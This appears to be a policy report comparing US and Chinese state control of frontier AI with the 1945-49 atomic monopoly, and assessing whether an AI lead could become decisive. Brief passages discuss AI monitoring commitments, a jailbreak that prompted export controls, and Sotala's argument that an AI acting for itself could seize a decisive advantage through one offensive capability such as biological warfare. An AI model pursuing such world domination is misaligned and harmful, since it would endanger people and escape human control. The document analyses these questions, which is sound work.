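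On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain an export licence before any foreign person could use either model, including those living in the United States. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) puts the order at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

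The models stayed off for nearly three weeks. Anthropic added a separate AI system to detect and block requests linked to the jailbreak, rather than retraining Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, while Mythos 5 went only to a limited group of vetted American organisations. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), Anthropic said that other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the order did little to restrict access to that capability.

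This legally binding order is the clearest case of the US government blocking a frontier model. But a developer that had already verified its users' nationalities could have kept serving Americans instead of shutting the model down worldwide. The order also came after the model's release and did not prevent Anthropic from training its next one.

An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system for testing models earlier, under which companies can submit advanced models to the US government up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). Officials reviewed the arrangements with leading developers at the White House in early August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about not being kept informed. Companies may take part willingly, but after what happened in June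 they also have a good reason not to annoy the Commerce Department.

The Chinese government has had a permanent legal power over AI releases since August 2023. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. The rules mainly cover content, such as material that might undermine the state, rather than dangerous abilities like hacking. They also exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they do not require approval to train even a very powerful model for internal use.

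### Promises and task forces

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. For now, the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI*. A "super intelligence company" in an official American document is therefore an AI company, whether or not it has anything this report would call superintelligence.

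The same day, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House accord. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026), the companies promised to monitor their models with strong internal controls, create teams for that purpose, work with independent outside auditors, and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams. They also said they would work to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

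Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Administration officials met representatives of SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set deadlines. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said they also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

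These promises could make the companies safer, but they give the government little direct control. The companies hire the auditors, and the committees are part of the companies' boards. An official who disliked an auditor's findings would need another power to act on them, such as the export controls used in June.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to report, which puts the deadline at 12 February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notice of incidents, and one of them, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, is to build a system for reporting breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

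The warning was stern, but the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting. Its charter asks it to consider whether AI companies should be legally required to report such incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If the task force recommends a requirement and Congress agrees, the government will know much more about what happens inside the companies. Until then, the task force can mostly coordinate and persuade.

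The Justice Department created its own task force in a memo of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to the National Law Review, the task force will organise criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend priorities for prosecutors, and develop guidance on judging companies' compliance measures. The memo is mainly about misuse of AI by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. Prosecutors can frighten a company, but they have to show that it broke a law, and no federal law requires a developer to get permission before training a frontier model.

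### Keeping others out

The June order shows that the US government can cut foreigners off from an American model, but not that it can keep other Americans from building one. Several companies are free to train frontier models, and the government has not tried to reserve the work for itself. The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic even gives the company's competitors more business by pushing the armed forces towards them.

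China restricts the movement of technology and people more than the United States does. In 2020, it added some AI technologies, including recommendation systems like TikTok's, to its list of exports that need a licence. In January 2026, the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of the AI start-up Manus complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment, even though Manus had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore.

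Government limits on people are harder to document. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because officials feared they might reveal secrets. As reported, this was an instruction rather than a published law, but a researcher who hoped for a career in China would probably follow it.

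Yet many Chinese developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to use. A government that wanted to keep frontier AI to itself would probably stop this before restricting researchers' holiday travel. Beijing seems to want to keep AI companies and their staff in China while letting much of what they produce spread abroad.

### How close this is to a takeover

| Form of control | United States | China |
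|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A stake in Intel (done); stakes in AI developers (talk) | A small stake in ByteDance with a board seat, and city investments in Zhipu (done) |
| Direction of research | A "Manhattan Project-like program" (talk) | Pressure over which chips to use (reported); targets for adoption (official policy) |
| Privileged access | Military contracts, and a ban on a company that refused the terms (law, still in dispute) | A duty to assist intelligence work (law) |
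| Blocking a release | The export order of June 2026 (law); early testing of models (voluntary) | Assessment and registration before public launch (law) |
| Excluding others | Limits on foreign users (law); no ban on private developers | Limits on technology exports (law); warnings against travel (reported); no ban on private developers |

There is little sign so far in the United States of the merger of companies that Aschenbrenner forecast. The government has become better at learning about models and interrupting their release, but it has not gained much say over what the companies train, and its accord leaves most of the monitoring to them. "Soft nationalisation" describes this better than "Manhattan Project", though even "soft nationalisation" seems too strong while the companies can still choose their own research and most of their customers.

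One reason the American government hasn't taken more control of AI companies may be that President Trump is excited about AI but not afraid of it. He says it may matter more than the Industrial Revolution, but has repeatedly called warnings about it a "hoax". An administration that sees AI's power but not its danger has less reason to interfere with companies that already give America the lead, and more reason to ask for a share of their profits.

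Both governments may have more control than the public record shows. A secret agreement to let an intelligence agency use a model first would not appear in a fact sheet, and Chinese officials can settle many matters by phone. Still, a full takeover would be hard to hide because it would involve thousands of employees, enormous data centres and, in the United States, shareholders who would expect compensation.

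A good test of a domestic monopoly is whether a developer can refuse the government and keep building frontier AI. Anthropic refused in February 2026, lost its place in the Pentagon's supply chain, and still released new models in June. To remove that option, a government would need to decide who may carry out the largest training runs, either reserving them for its own project or dictating the terms on which companies do them. It would also need enough control over chips and data centres to stop anyone who disobeyed. In China, the clearest signs of a monopoly would be that developers stopped publishing leading models and the best chips went to a single state-directed laboratory.

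## The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949

For four years after the Second World War, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and from 1946 no American company could legally own one. The government therefore held both kinds of monopoly. This is the closest historical case to a single state holding superintelligence, so it lets us test whether states monopolise such technology and whether a monopoly lets them dominate.

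### Who owned the bomb

The Manhattan Project belonged to the state from the start. Fear of a German bomb drove it, but the historian David Holloway points out in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Germany had decided in 1942 not to make a serious effort. For about three years, the Americans were racing a country that was not seriously trying to build a bomb. Britain set aside its own work and joined them as a junior partner in 1943. Germany had already lost by the time the project had two bombs ready in August 1945, and President Truman used them on Japan.

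A year later, Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians to run the technology in peacetime. The Act made the Commission the sole owner of every plant that could produce enough fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes) for a bomb. The Commission also owned all such material in the country, including any that a private laboratory made with its own money, though it had to pay compensation. Companies could run the plants under contract, with frequent inspections. The Commission could make bombs only with the president's consent, which he had to renew at least once a year.

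The Act also created a category of "restricted data", which covered almost everything about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power. Anyone who passed such data to a foreign country in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty if the jury recommended it.

The Act also ended Britain's access. It barred exchanges of information with any other nation, even about industrial uses, until Congress declared that enforceable international safeguards existed. It made no exception for Britain or Canada, which had contributed people and technology to the wartime project. *Public Law 235* (1951) relaxed the rules slightly that October, and Britain tested its own bomb a year later.

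This supports the claim that states monopolise revolutionary weapons, but the American government had very little to take from private owners. It had paid for the whole project, and there was no atomic industry with shareholders and customers to object. The Act is good evidence that a state will keep such a weapon it already has, but weaker evidence that a state will seize one from private owners.

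The monopoly also allowed independent research. Congress told the Commission to distribute fissionable material to researchers in amounts too small for a bomb. Congress wanted to control the scarce material without stopping research in physics. A similar law for AI might put the largest data centres under public ownership and leave university researchers alone.

### The offer to give it up

In 1946 the American government also proposed to end its monopoly. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, named after the State Department's Dean Acheson and the public official David Lilienthal, drew on technical advice from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. The report was submitted secretly in March. It leaked almost at once, and the State Department then published it, according to the history blog *Restricted Data* (2013).

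The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 concluded that ordinary inspections could not stop the spread of atomic weapons. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs, and the Authority would in effect take over the monopoly.

Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to take a version of this proposal to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch added penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto.

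The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse. It would have had to admit inspectors and halt its own programme first, while the Americans kept their bombs until some later stage. Without its veto, it would have had no protection against a UN majority friendly to Washington. Even if the Americans had dismantled every bomb, their scientists would still have known how to build one.

Washington's sincerity is also open to doubt. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that radical schemes for controlling a dangerous technology can win broad support, though that support can be "tenuous and cynical". A government can safely back a generous plan if it expects the other side to reject it.

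The talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial measures may be far more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, blames the talks' failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. The order of the steps probably mattered as much, since each side wanted the other to disarm or open up first.

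### A small arsenal

Published counts of the early American stockpile differ. The lower figures below come from the US Department of Energy, and the higher ones from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* by the NRDC, an American environmental group.

| Year | Bombs, lower count | Bombs, higher count | Total yield in megatons (lower count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
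| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |

By either count, the United States had very few bombs for the first two years. About a month after Hiroshima, the air force asked for at least 123 and ideally 466. By the lower count, the stockpile did not reach that minimum until 1949.

Few Americans knew how small the arsenal was. In 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's main author, complained that the public could not tell whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). Moscow had a better idea of the arsenal's size because Klaus Fuchs, a Manhattan Project physicist, was spying for it, so the secrecy may have hidden more from Congress than from Stalin.

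The bombs were also hard to deliver. Until mid-1948 the air force had only 30 to 35 aircraft that could carry them, and these needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A team of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack, and not one crew hit its target. Half of the simulated bombs fell more than about 3 kilometres from the target, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy it.

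American planners therefore did not expect the bomb to win a war by itself. Soviet forces in Europe were far larger than Western ones, and in 1948 American intelligence thought they could overrun the continent in about six months. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The war plan that followed, Offtackle, assumed Western armies would lose most of Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and then fight their way back as they had in 1944. According to Holloway, Soviet planners seem to have pictured the war in much the same way.

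### What the monopoly bought

The bomb gained the Americans little in negotiations. Stalin expected them to use it as a threat, and he responded with what he called "tenacity and steadfastness". His diplomats took a hard line at the first big postwar conference, in London in September 1945, because he thought any concession would invite more pressure. He then imposed communist governments across most of eastern Europe. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), in an account of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*, notes that Washington never worked out a clear strategy for using the bomb to win concessions.

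The monopoly did not prevent the Berlin blockade either. In June 1948 the Soviet Union, alarmed by Western plans for a West German state, cut the roads, railways and canals into the Western-held parts of the city. The Americans and British supplied these areas by air. Truman also sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although these particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs and Soviet intelligence probably knew it.

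Still, the Soviet side was careful. It did not jam the radars that guided the airlift, and its officials kept working with Western ones to manage air traffic. In May 1949 Stalin lifted the blockade without having stopped the creation of a West German state. There is little direct evidence that he weighed the bomb in these decisions, but he privately feared it, and open war was the most likely way for Moscow to come under atomic attack. Holloway concludes that the monopoly made the Soviet Union both more cautious about using force and less willing to compromise. The monopoly also gave the Americans the confidence to promise to defend western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949.

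One objection is that the United States never tried to dominate anyone. It sent most of its soldiers home and at first built bombs slowly. By the lower count, the stockpile more than tripled in 1949 alone, so a government that wanted an overwhelming arsenal might have built one sooner. The objection is fair, and it means the case cannot show what a ruthless monopolist would have achieved. But even a ruthless monopolist would have had to deal with a Soviet army that could reach the English Channel.

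### The case for striking first

Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Quester (2000), in *Nuclear monopoly*, asks why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union, or at least threaten to, before the Soviets had the bomb. According to a review by Blackwell, in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, the advocates of preventive war Quester discusses include Winston Churchill, Manhattan Project director General Leslie Groves, the mathematician John von Neumann, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell.

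Russell is the most surprising name, since he later campaigned for nuclear disarmament. His argument had three steps:

1. The Soviet Union would soon get the bomb.
2. Once both sides had it, they would probably fight a war that destroyed civilisation.
3. A threat now, or even a one-sided war, could prevent that at a much lower cost in lives.

The first step was correct. The second has not come true so far, though people in the 1940s could not have known that. The third was doubtful even then, because bombing would not have removed Soviet knowledge of physics. Russell hoped a world government would make the result permanent. Quester thinks a war would have fallen far short of a lasting solution.

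Quester argues that the United States held back because a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study commissioned by the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, also puts moral aversion first. It adds that the diplomat George Kennan thought Stalin much less reckless than Hitler, which made waiting seem safer. Truman would also have needed an incident that made Moscow look like the aggressor. The first clear one came in Korea in June 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

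The moral explanation is hard to separate from the military one. Officials who are told that destroying seventy cities would not win a war do not need very strong scruples to decide against starting it. American officials also expected their monopoly to last longer than it did. American restraint in the 1940s is therefore only modest evidence that a government would hold back if it had a weapon that promised a quick victory with few deaths.

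### How the monopoly ended

Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge. The Soviet Union was in ruins and short of uranium, but it had capable physicists, good spies and a published American account of the methods used to build the bomb. According to a review of *Stalin and the Bomb*, the physicist Georgy Flerov had noticed during the war that articles on nuclear topics had suddenly vanished from American journals, which suggested that the research had become secret.

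The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, twenty months after its government's target date but several years before the Central Intelligence Agency had thought it probable. Fuchs's information helped, but Soviet engineers still had to build the reactors and plants that produced the plutonium.

The Americans lost their monopoly that day but kept their lead. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November. Truman responded by pressing ahead with a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. The United States tested its first full design in November 1952, and the Soviet Union matched it three years later.

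### How far the comparison with AI holds

Companies developed frontier AI, which weakens predictions of nationalisation based on the events of 1946. AI is also already a civilian product. Congress stated in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 that the effects of atomic energy on civilian life were not yet known. The Act required a licence, a report on the likely effects, and ninety days for Congress to consider the report before any commercial use could begin. A similar rule for AI would interrupt thousands of businesses that already depend on it.

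The failure of atomic secrecy is a fairly good guide to AI. Armed guards and censorship could not keep the bomb's design from Moscow, and companies that sell access to their models over the internet are unlikely to do better. Theft could end an AI monopoly much faster, however. The Soviet Union needed years to turn the design it got from Fuchs into a bomb, but stolen weights are a finished product, so the monopoly could end within hours. The thief would still need chips and skilled people to train the next model.

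A bomb test is also much easier to recognise than a breakthrough in AI. Everyone knew in August 1945 that the Americans had the bomb, and American aircraft detected fallout from the Soviet test within days. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* notes that future technologies may not do such visible harm before governments try to control them. That would make it harder to win support for a new Baruch Plan. It would also leave governments unsure whether anyone had a monopoly, and a state might act on the mere suspicion that its rival had one.

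The Soviet reaction is probably the best guide to what a rival would do. Stalin refused to give in to American pressure and built his own bomb at enormous cost, and neither decision depended on anything specific to nuclear physics. China's leaders could respond the same way to an American lead in superintelligence if they had enough time.

The events of 1945 to 1949 might not be a good guide to AI, because an advantage in AI could grow in a way that the atomic one did not. Having more bombs did not make the next one easier to design. In an intelligence explosion, where AI systems speed up the development of their successors, a one-year lead could widen until the rival had no realistic chance of catching up. If progress stays steadier, a government with a one-year lead may find itself in Truman's position, with a frightening weapon and no good way to use it before its rival has one too.

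## When a lead in AI becomes decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom says that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The American atomic monopoly fell well short of that standard. The actor could be a state, a company or an AI system, and it may choose not to use its advantage. If it does use it, it can create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top.

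People often use similar words for much smaller advantages. A company that sells the first AI able to replace accountants may earn billions before competitors copy it, but those profits don't give it the power to rule. A military edge, such as better drones, makes a state more likely to win a war, though the loser may still bargain or rebuild. Katzke and Futerman write of a "decisive military advantage", which would let a state overcome a rival's armed forces. This is closer to Bostrom's idea, but a state could defeat one rival without dominating the rest of the world.

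Being much stronger than an opponent is often not enough to control it. Mateusz points out that the United States was far more powerful than its enemies in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but did not get the political result it wanted in any of those wars. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, and that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

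### The argument and its arithmetic

The argument that AI could give a state this kind of advantage has four premises:

1. One state has better AI than any other.
2. Progress speeds up before the others catch up.
3. The leader turns its better AI into material power, such as weapons, factories or control of other countries' computers.
4. The leader keeps its advantage long enough to use it.

The same lead in time gives a larger advantage when AI progresses faster. If AI capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months makes the leader 2^(L/D) times as capable as its rival.

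| Capability doubles every | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 13-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4.5 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 9.5 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 8,192 times |

Two officials could agree that their country is six months ahead in AI, yet one might expect that lead to give a 1.4-fold advantage and the other a 64-fold advantage.

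The formula treats the doubling time as constant, but in an intelligence explosion it would shrink. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. After a little over eleven months the leader has doubled its capability four times, while a rival six months behind on the same path is still finishing its first doubling. The leader is then almost nine times as capable, instead of twice. (On paper, capability becomes infinite after twelve months, so something would have to slow the process down.)

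The formula also treats the lead as fixed, although a rival can shorten it by copying the leader. And it ignores quantity. A state with slightly worse AI but many more chips can run more copies of its AI, and might get more work done.

The biggest difficulty is that nobody knows how to measure "capability" in units that correspond to power. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rates models on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about twelve times the odds. GPT-5.5 would therefore solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving. That difference could matter enormously if the task is breaking into a military network, but it hardly matters if the task is a school mathematics problem.

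Some researchers measure AI capability by the length of the tasks a model can finish, in hours of skilled human work. This measure also doesn't translate directly into military power. A model that moves from four-hour tasks to eight-hour ones does not necessarily double its owner's military strength.

### Dominance through growth

Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case that a lead in AI could be decisive in "The Free World Must Prevail", another essay in *Situational Awareness*. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robots would then take over physical work, and the economy might grow by tens of percent a year. Within a decade at most, the leader would have a far larger economy than its rivals and enough robot factories to build billions of drones.

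Aschenbrenner's historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war lasting 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

A century of progress in a decade is about ten years of progress per year. At that pace, a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would indeed match the coalition's lead over Iraq, but a lead of seven months would equal only about six years of ordinary military progress. Aschenbrenner thinks months could be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast, because the first superintelligences might disable an enemy's forces by hacking. In that case the advantage would come from hacking, and economic growth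 would hardly matter.

The argument from growth also depends on the rival staying out of the boom for a long time. If two economies start at equal size and one grows by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 3 percent, the first is about ten times as large after ten years. But if the second economy starts its own boom one year after the first, it stays only about a fifth smaller for as long as both keep growing at 30 percent. To dominate through growth, the leader would have to delay its rival's development of the same technology by years.

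### Dominance without sudden progress

Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argues that an AI could gain a decisive advantage without becoming vastly more intelligent than everyone else. It would only need to be better at attacking than others are at defending in one crucial area, such as biological warfare. A small edge could be enough if attack is easier than defence. Sotala cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that defenders have to succeed every time, while an attacker has to succeed only once.

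However, Sotala was writing about an AI that acts for itself, and the argument is weaker for a state. Unlike an AI, a state has citizens who can catch a disease, which is why countries generally avoid using engineered pandemics against their enemies. Sotala also notes that any destructive plan requires the ability to rebuild afterwards, and a state that wrecked the world economy would suffer along with everyone else. Cyberattacks suit a state better because it can aim them at chosen targets.

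The Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires is another possible example of a small force with a decisive edge. In the comments on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, one reader argued that a few hundred Spaniards had defeated millions of people twice, so it was not a fluke. Others answered that disease and many local allies were responsible for much of the Spanish success. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find local allies too. A leading state could also do so, but the conquest is still a poor comparison for the United States and China, because the Aztecs could not make last year's Spanish weapons, whereas Chinese companies can build something close to last year's American AI.

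According to an estimate in the same discussion, a team with a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A great power would need a much smaller productivity gain because it already has a large economy and an army, so a lead too small to be decisive for a start-up might be decisive for a state.

### How far ahead the United States is

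By most estimates, American companies are about half a year ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. The gap was only about two months on the tests that DeepSeek reported, but CAISI's figure is the better guide because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public.

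The real lead may be longer, since American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to account for this.

It is harder to say whether the gap is growing. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the gap in test scores at 6 percent, down from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. On cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV. But in late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could grow to nine months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then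 scored 65 on a widely used index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. A recent change in the index's methods had slightly lowered Chinese models' scores relative to others, so some of that difference may come from the new methods rather than a growing gap.

Even a single index can give different estimates of a lead. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones, or eight points on its index. Yet the leading score has risen by 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take nearly seven months. The two estimates differ partly because progress comes in jumps, when companies release models. scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines for this reason in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* These figures mostly measure how long ago the leader was where its rival is now. A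 government deciding whether to race needs to know how long the rival will take to reach the leader's present level, which depends on what both of them do next.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, concluded from a lead of six to nine months that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A one-month lead means about 6 percent more capability if capability doubles every year, and 100 percent more if it doubles every month. Sacks's conclusion therefore depends on the pace of progress at least as much as on the size of the lead.

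### Whether progress is speeding up

So far, public test results show fast, steady progress rather than an explosion. Epoch AI finds that the leading score on its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. The score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Progress sped up with reasoning models but has not clearly sped up again.

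This is modest evidence against the view that AI is already making AI research much faster. It isn't conclusive, because the index has no natural unit, so a straight line could hide a growing real-world effect, and companies may have better unreleased models. AI might also be speeding up the research while the remaining problems get harder, which would keep the line straight until the help began to outweigh the difficulty.

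The pace could plausibly change. As ChinaTalk notes, AI research is mostly software work, so a model that can program on its own can help build its successor. But much of that work is running experiments, which need chips, and an AI that writes code in a minute may still wait days for the results. Any confident doubling time for self-improvement is a guess because, as Mateusz says, we don't know what conditions it requires or where its limits lie.

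Grace argued in the reading group that until an AI system does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which must therefore be improving at a similar speed. A leader would pull away only after that point. Segal thinks smaller AI powers might then never catch up. China is a harder case, because a rival seven months behind might reach the same point seven months later. The leader would have to do something decisive in the meantime.

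The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed in the same discussion that very fast changes in capability could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. His view still seems right for most routes to domination, though Sotala's argument about a single offensive skill describes a partial exception.

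### Copying and theft

The American lead would probably be about twice as long if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models. They do this mainly through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank whose work ChinaTalk describes. The institute estimates that this should put the American companies about 13 months ahead, but that distillation cuts the lead by about 6.5 months.

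A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings. If each doubling adds about the same amount of time to a lead, these figures imply that it adds a little over three months, so a lead of 6.5 months is roughly equivalent to having four times as much computing power. That is a large advantage for a company but much smaller than people usually imagine when they talk about dominating the world.

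American companies have reported large-scale copying of their models. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese developers had run about 16 million exchanges with its models, and in September it described an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats such campaigns as part of a wider effort to make up for China's shortage of computing power. But Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the operations Anthropic described "very mixed", since developers can also use another company's model for fairly routine work such as cleaning up data.

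Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs of copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the amount of data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent. But ChinaTalk points out that a customer who uses a model to write software still has to see the code and the model's actions. A Chinese company can test that code, keep what works and train on it. Programming is also the most important skill for automating AI research.

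Some copying doesn't require access to the model. Once a company shows that something is possible, others know that it's worth trying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

A government takeover could therefore lengthen the lead. If the United States stopped selling its best models and used them only in secret, Chinese companies would have much less to copy, and the gap might grow towards 13 months. But the country would lose the revenue that helps pay for the next model, and would still have to guard against spies.

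Aschenbrenner fears that China could steal an automated AI researcher, start its own intelligence explosion and overtake the United States by being less careful. But with a sixteenth of the computing power, China could run far fewer copies of the stolen researcher. Theft would do much more damage if good ideas were scarce than if chips were.

### Chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Anthropic calls the chip controls "incredibly successful". The company competes with Chinese developers and benefits from the controls, so its word alone isn't enough, but independent researchers also see a shortage of computing power at Chinese AI companies. Kyle Chan told a House committee on China in written testimony that the shortage is due partly to export controls and partly to the companies having less money.

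Chinese companies have got around the controls by smuggling chips and renting them in other Asian countries. The Commerce Department recently tightened its rules on renting. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, says Zhipu has allegedly delayed new models as a result. If so, the controls can add to the lead even after years of evasion.

China could also make its own chips. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that somewhat older chips would be good enough, and that electricity would become the main limit on the largest data centres. China builds power stations much faster than the United States. But Qian says in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that advanced chips and memory are still the main constraint, and that abundant power can't make up for a shortage of them. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028.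 Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines used for the most advanced chips.

The controls give the United States more time, but nobody has said how much time would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country needed to be before it could safely slow down, and none of them had a clear answer.

### From better models to more power

A better model doesn't automatically make a country stronger, because people still have to build the weapons it designs and learn to use them. Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power from general-purpose technologies mainly by spreading them through the economy, which can take decades. Paul Scharre, a military analyst, says competition in AI depends on institutions as well as data, computing power and talent, because armies differ in how well they adopt new technology.

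China seems to be betting on this view, whether by choice or because it lacks chips. *Two Loops* (2026), a report from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a Chinese strategy of winning through "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" instead of a single breakthrough. Qian warns that people often mistake China's ambitions for achievements, so a plan to put AI in every factory is weak evidence that the factories are using it well.

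Slow adoption would hurt both countries, but it especially weakens the argument that the leader can dominate, because a seven-month lead in models gives little advantage if the army takes five years to buy new technology.

Aschenbrenner answers that AI could automate industry as well as research. Robots would build factories, which would build more robots. This could happen eventually, but the formula for models also applies to factories. If robot factories took a year to double in number, a seven-month lead would give the leader 1.5 times as many as its rival. The number of factories would have to double every month or two to give the leader an overwhelming advantage.

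The country with the best AI might not have the most factories. Aschenbrenner himself says that China added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. China, with slightly older AI but a larger industrial base, might produce more drones than the country with the best AI.

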